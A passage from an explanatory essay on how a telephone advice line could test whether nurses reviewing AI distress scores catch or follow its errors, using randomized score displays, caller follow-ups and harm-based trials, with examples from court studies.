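*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) used this kind of count for a tool that helps people check court files. Correct recommendations saved assisted reviewers from errors more often than wrong recommendations led them into errors that unassisted reviewers avoided. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a less favorable result from a randomized field trial in which some judges saw a risk score before deciding whether to release defendants awaiting trial. The judges followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, yet the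 trial found no effect. The tool would have seemed influential if the court had published only the 70% figure. The review also describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, so a service should look at individual nurses as well as the average.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these counts require somebody to know which callers were in acute distress. A reviewer can check whether a court file contains a required document, but there is no such record of what a caller felt. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that even the categories are uncertain, since fatigue may come from lack of sleep or be a symptom of depression.

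Some tests of human review don't require knowing what callers actually felt. A service could play the same past recordings to two groups of nurses, randomly choosing which group sees a score of 0.3 and which sees 0.85. If the first group called 20% of recordings urgent and the second 45%, the displayed score would have changed at least a quarter of the judgements. Stewart and Kukucka used random confidence scores to study face matching. This method measures how much nurses follow the displayed score, but it can't establish whether following the real scores would be a mistake. It is still better than asking nurses how much the score influenced them. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, propose a questionnaire because no simple measure of a reviewer's mental effort exists, but Glickman and Sharot's participants were poor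 judges of how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

The caller's own later report is the most direct substitute for a known answer. But memory is unreliable, and a caller who got help quickly may remember less distress than one who waited. Many people also won't answer the follow-up call. Suppose the service rings 100 callers whom nurses had returned to the ordinary queue, 60 answer, and six of them say they had been in acute distress. The true share of the 100 could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 40 had been in acute distress, to 46%, if all of them had. People in the worst state may be the least likely to answer, so the service shouldn't assume that the 40 who didn't answer resemble the 60 who did.

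A test could instead use later events, such as a second call that night or a hospital admission. These are easier to verify than feelings, but someone can be desperate and come to no harm, and a quick response may prevent those events.

A service can partly avoid this problem by testing whether review reduces harm instead of whether it identifies feelings. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The advice line could randomly choose which nurses see the scores and compare what happens to their callers. Each nurse should stay in one group, because people who have worked with a biased AI can repeat its bias when they later work alone. Serious harm is rare, however, so detecting a difference would take many calls. If one caller in 1,000 came to serious harm and showing the scores prevented a fifth of these cases, the service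 would need about 700,000 calls to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 calls a day, that would take almost two years, so the service would have to rely mostly on more common outcomes, such as repeat calls and how long people waited for help they turned out to need.
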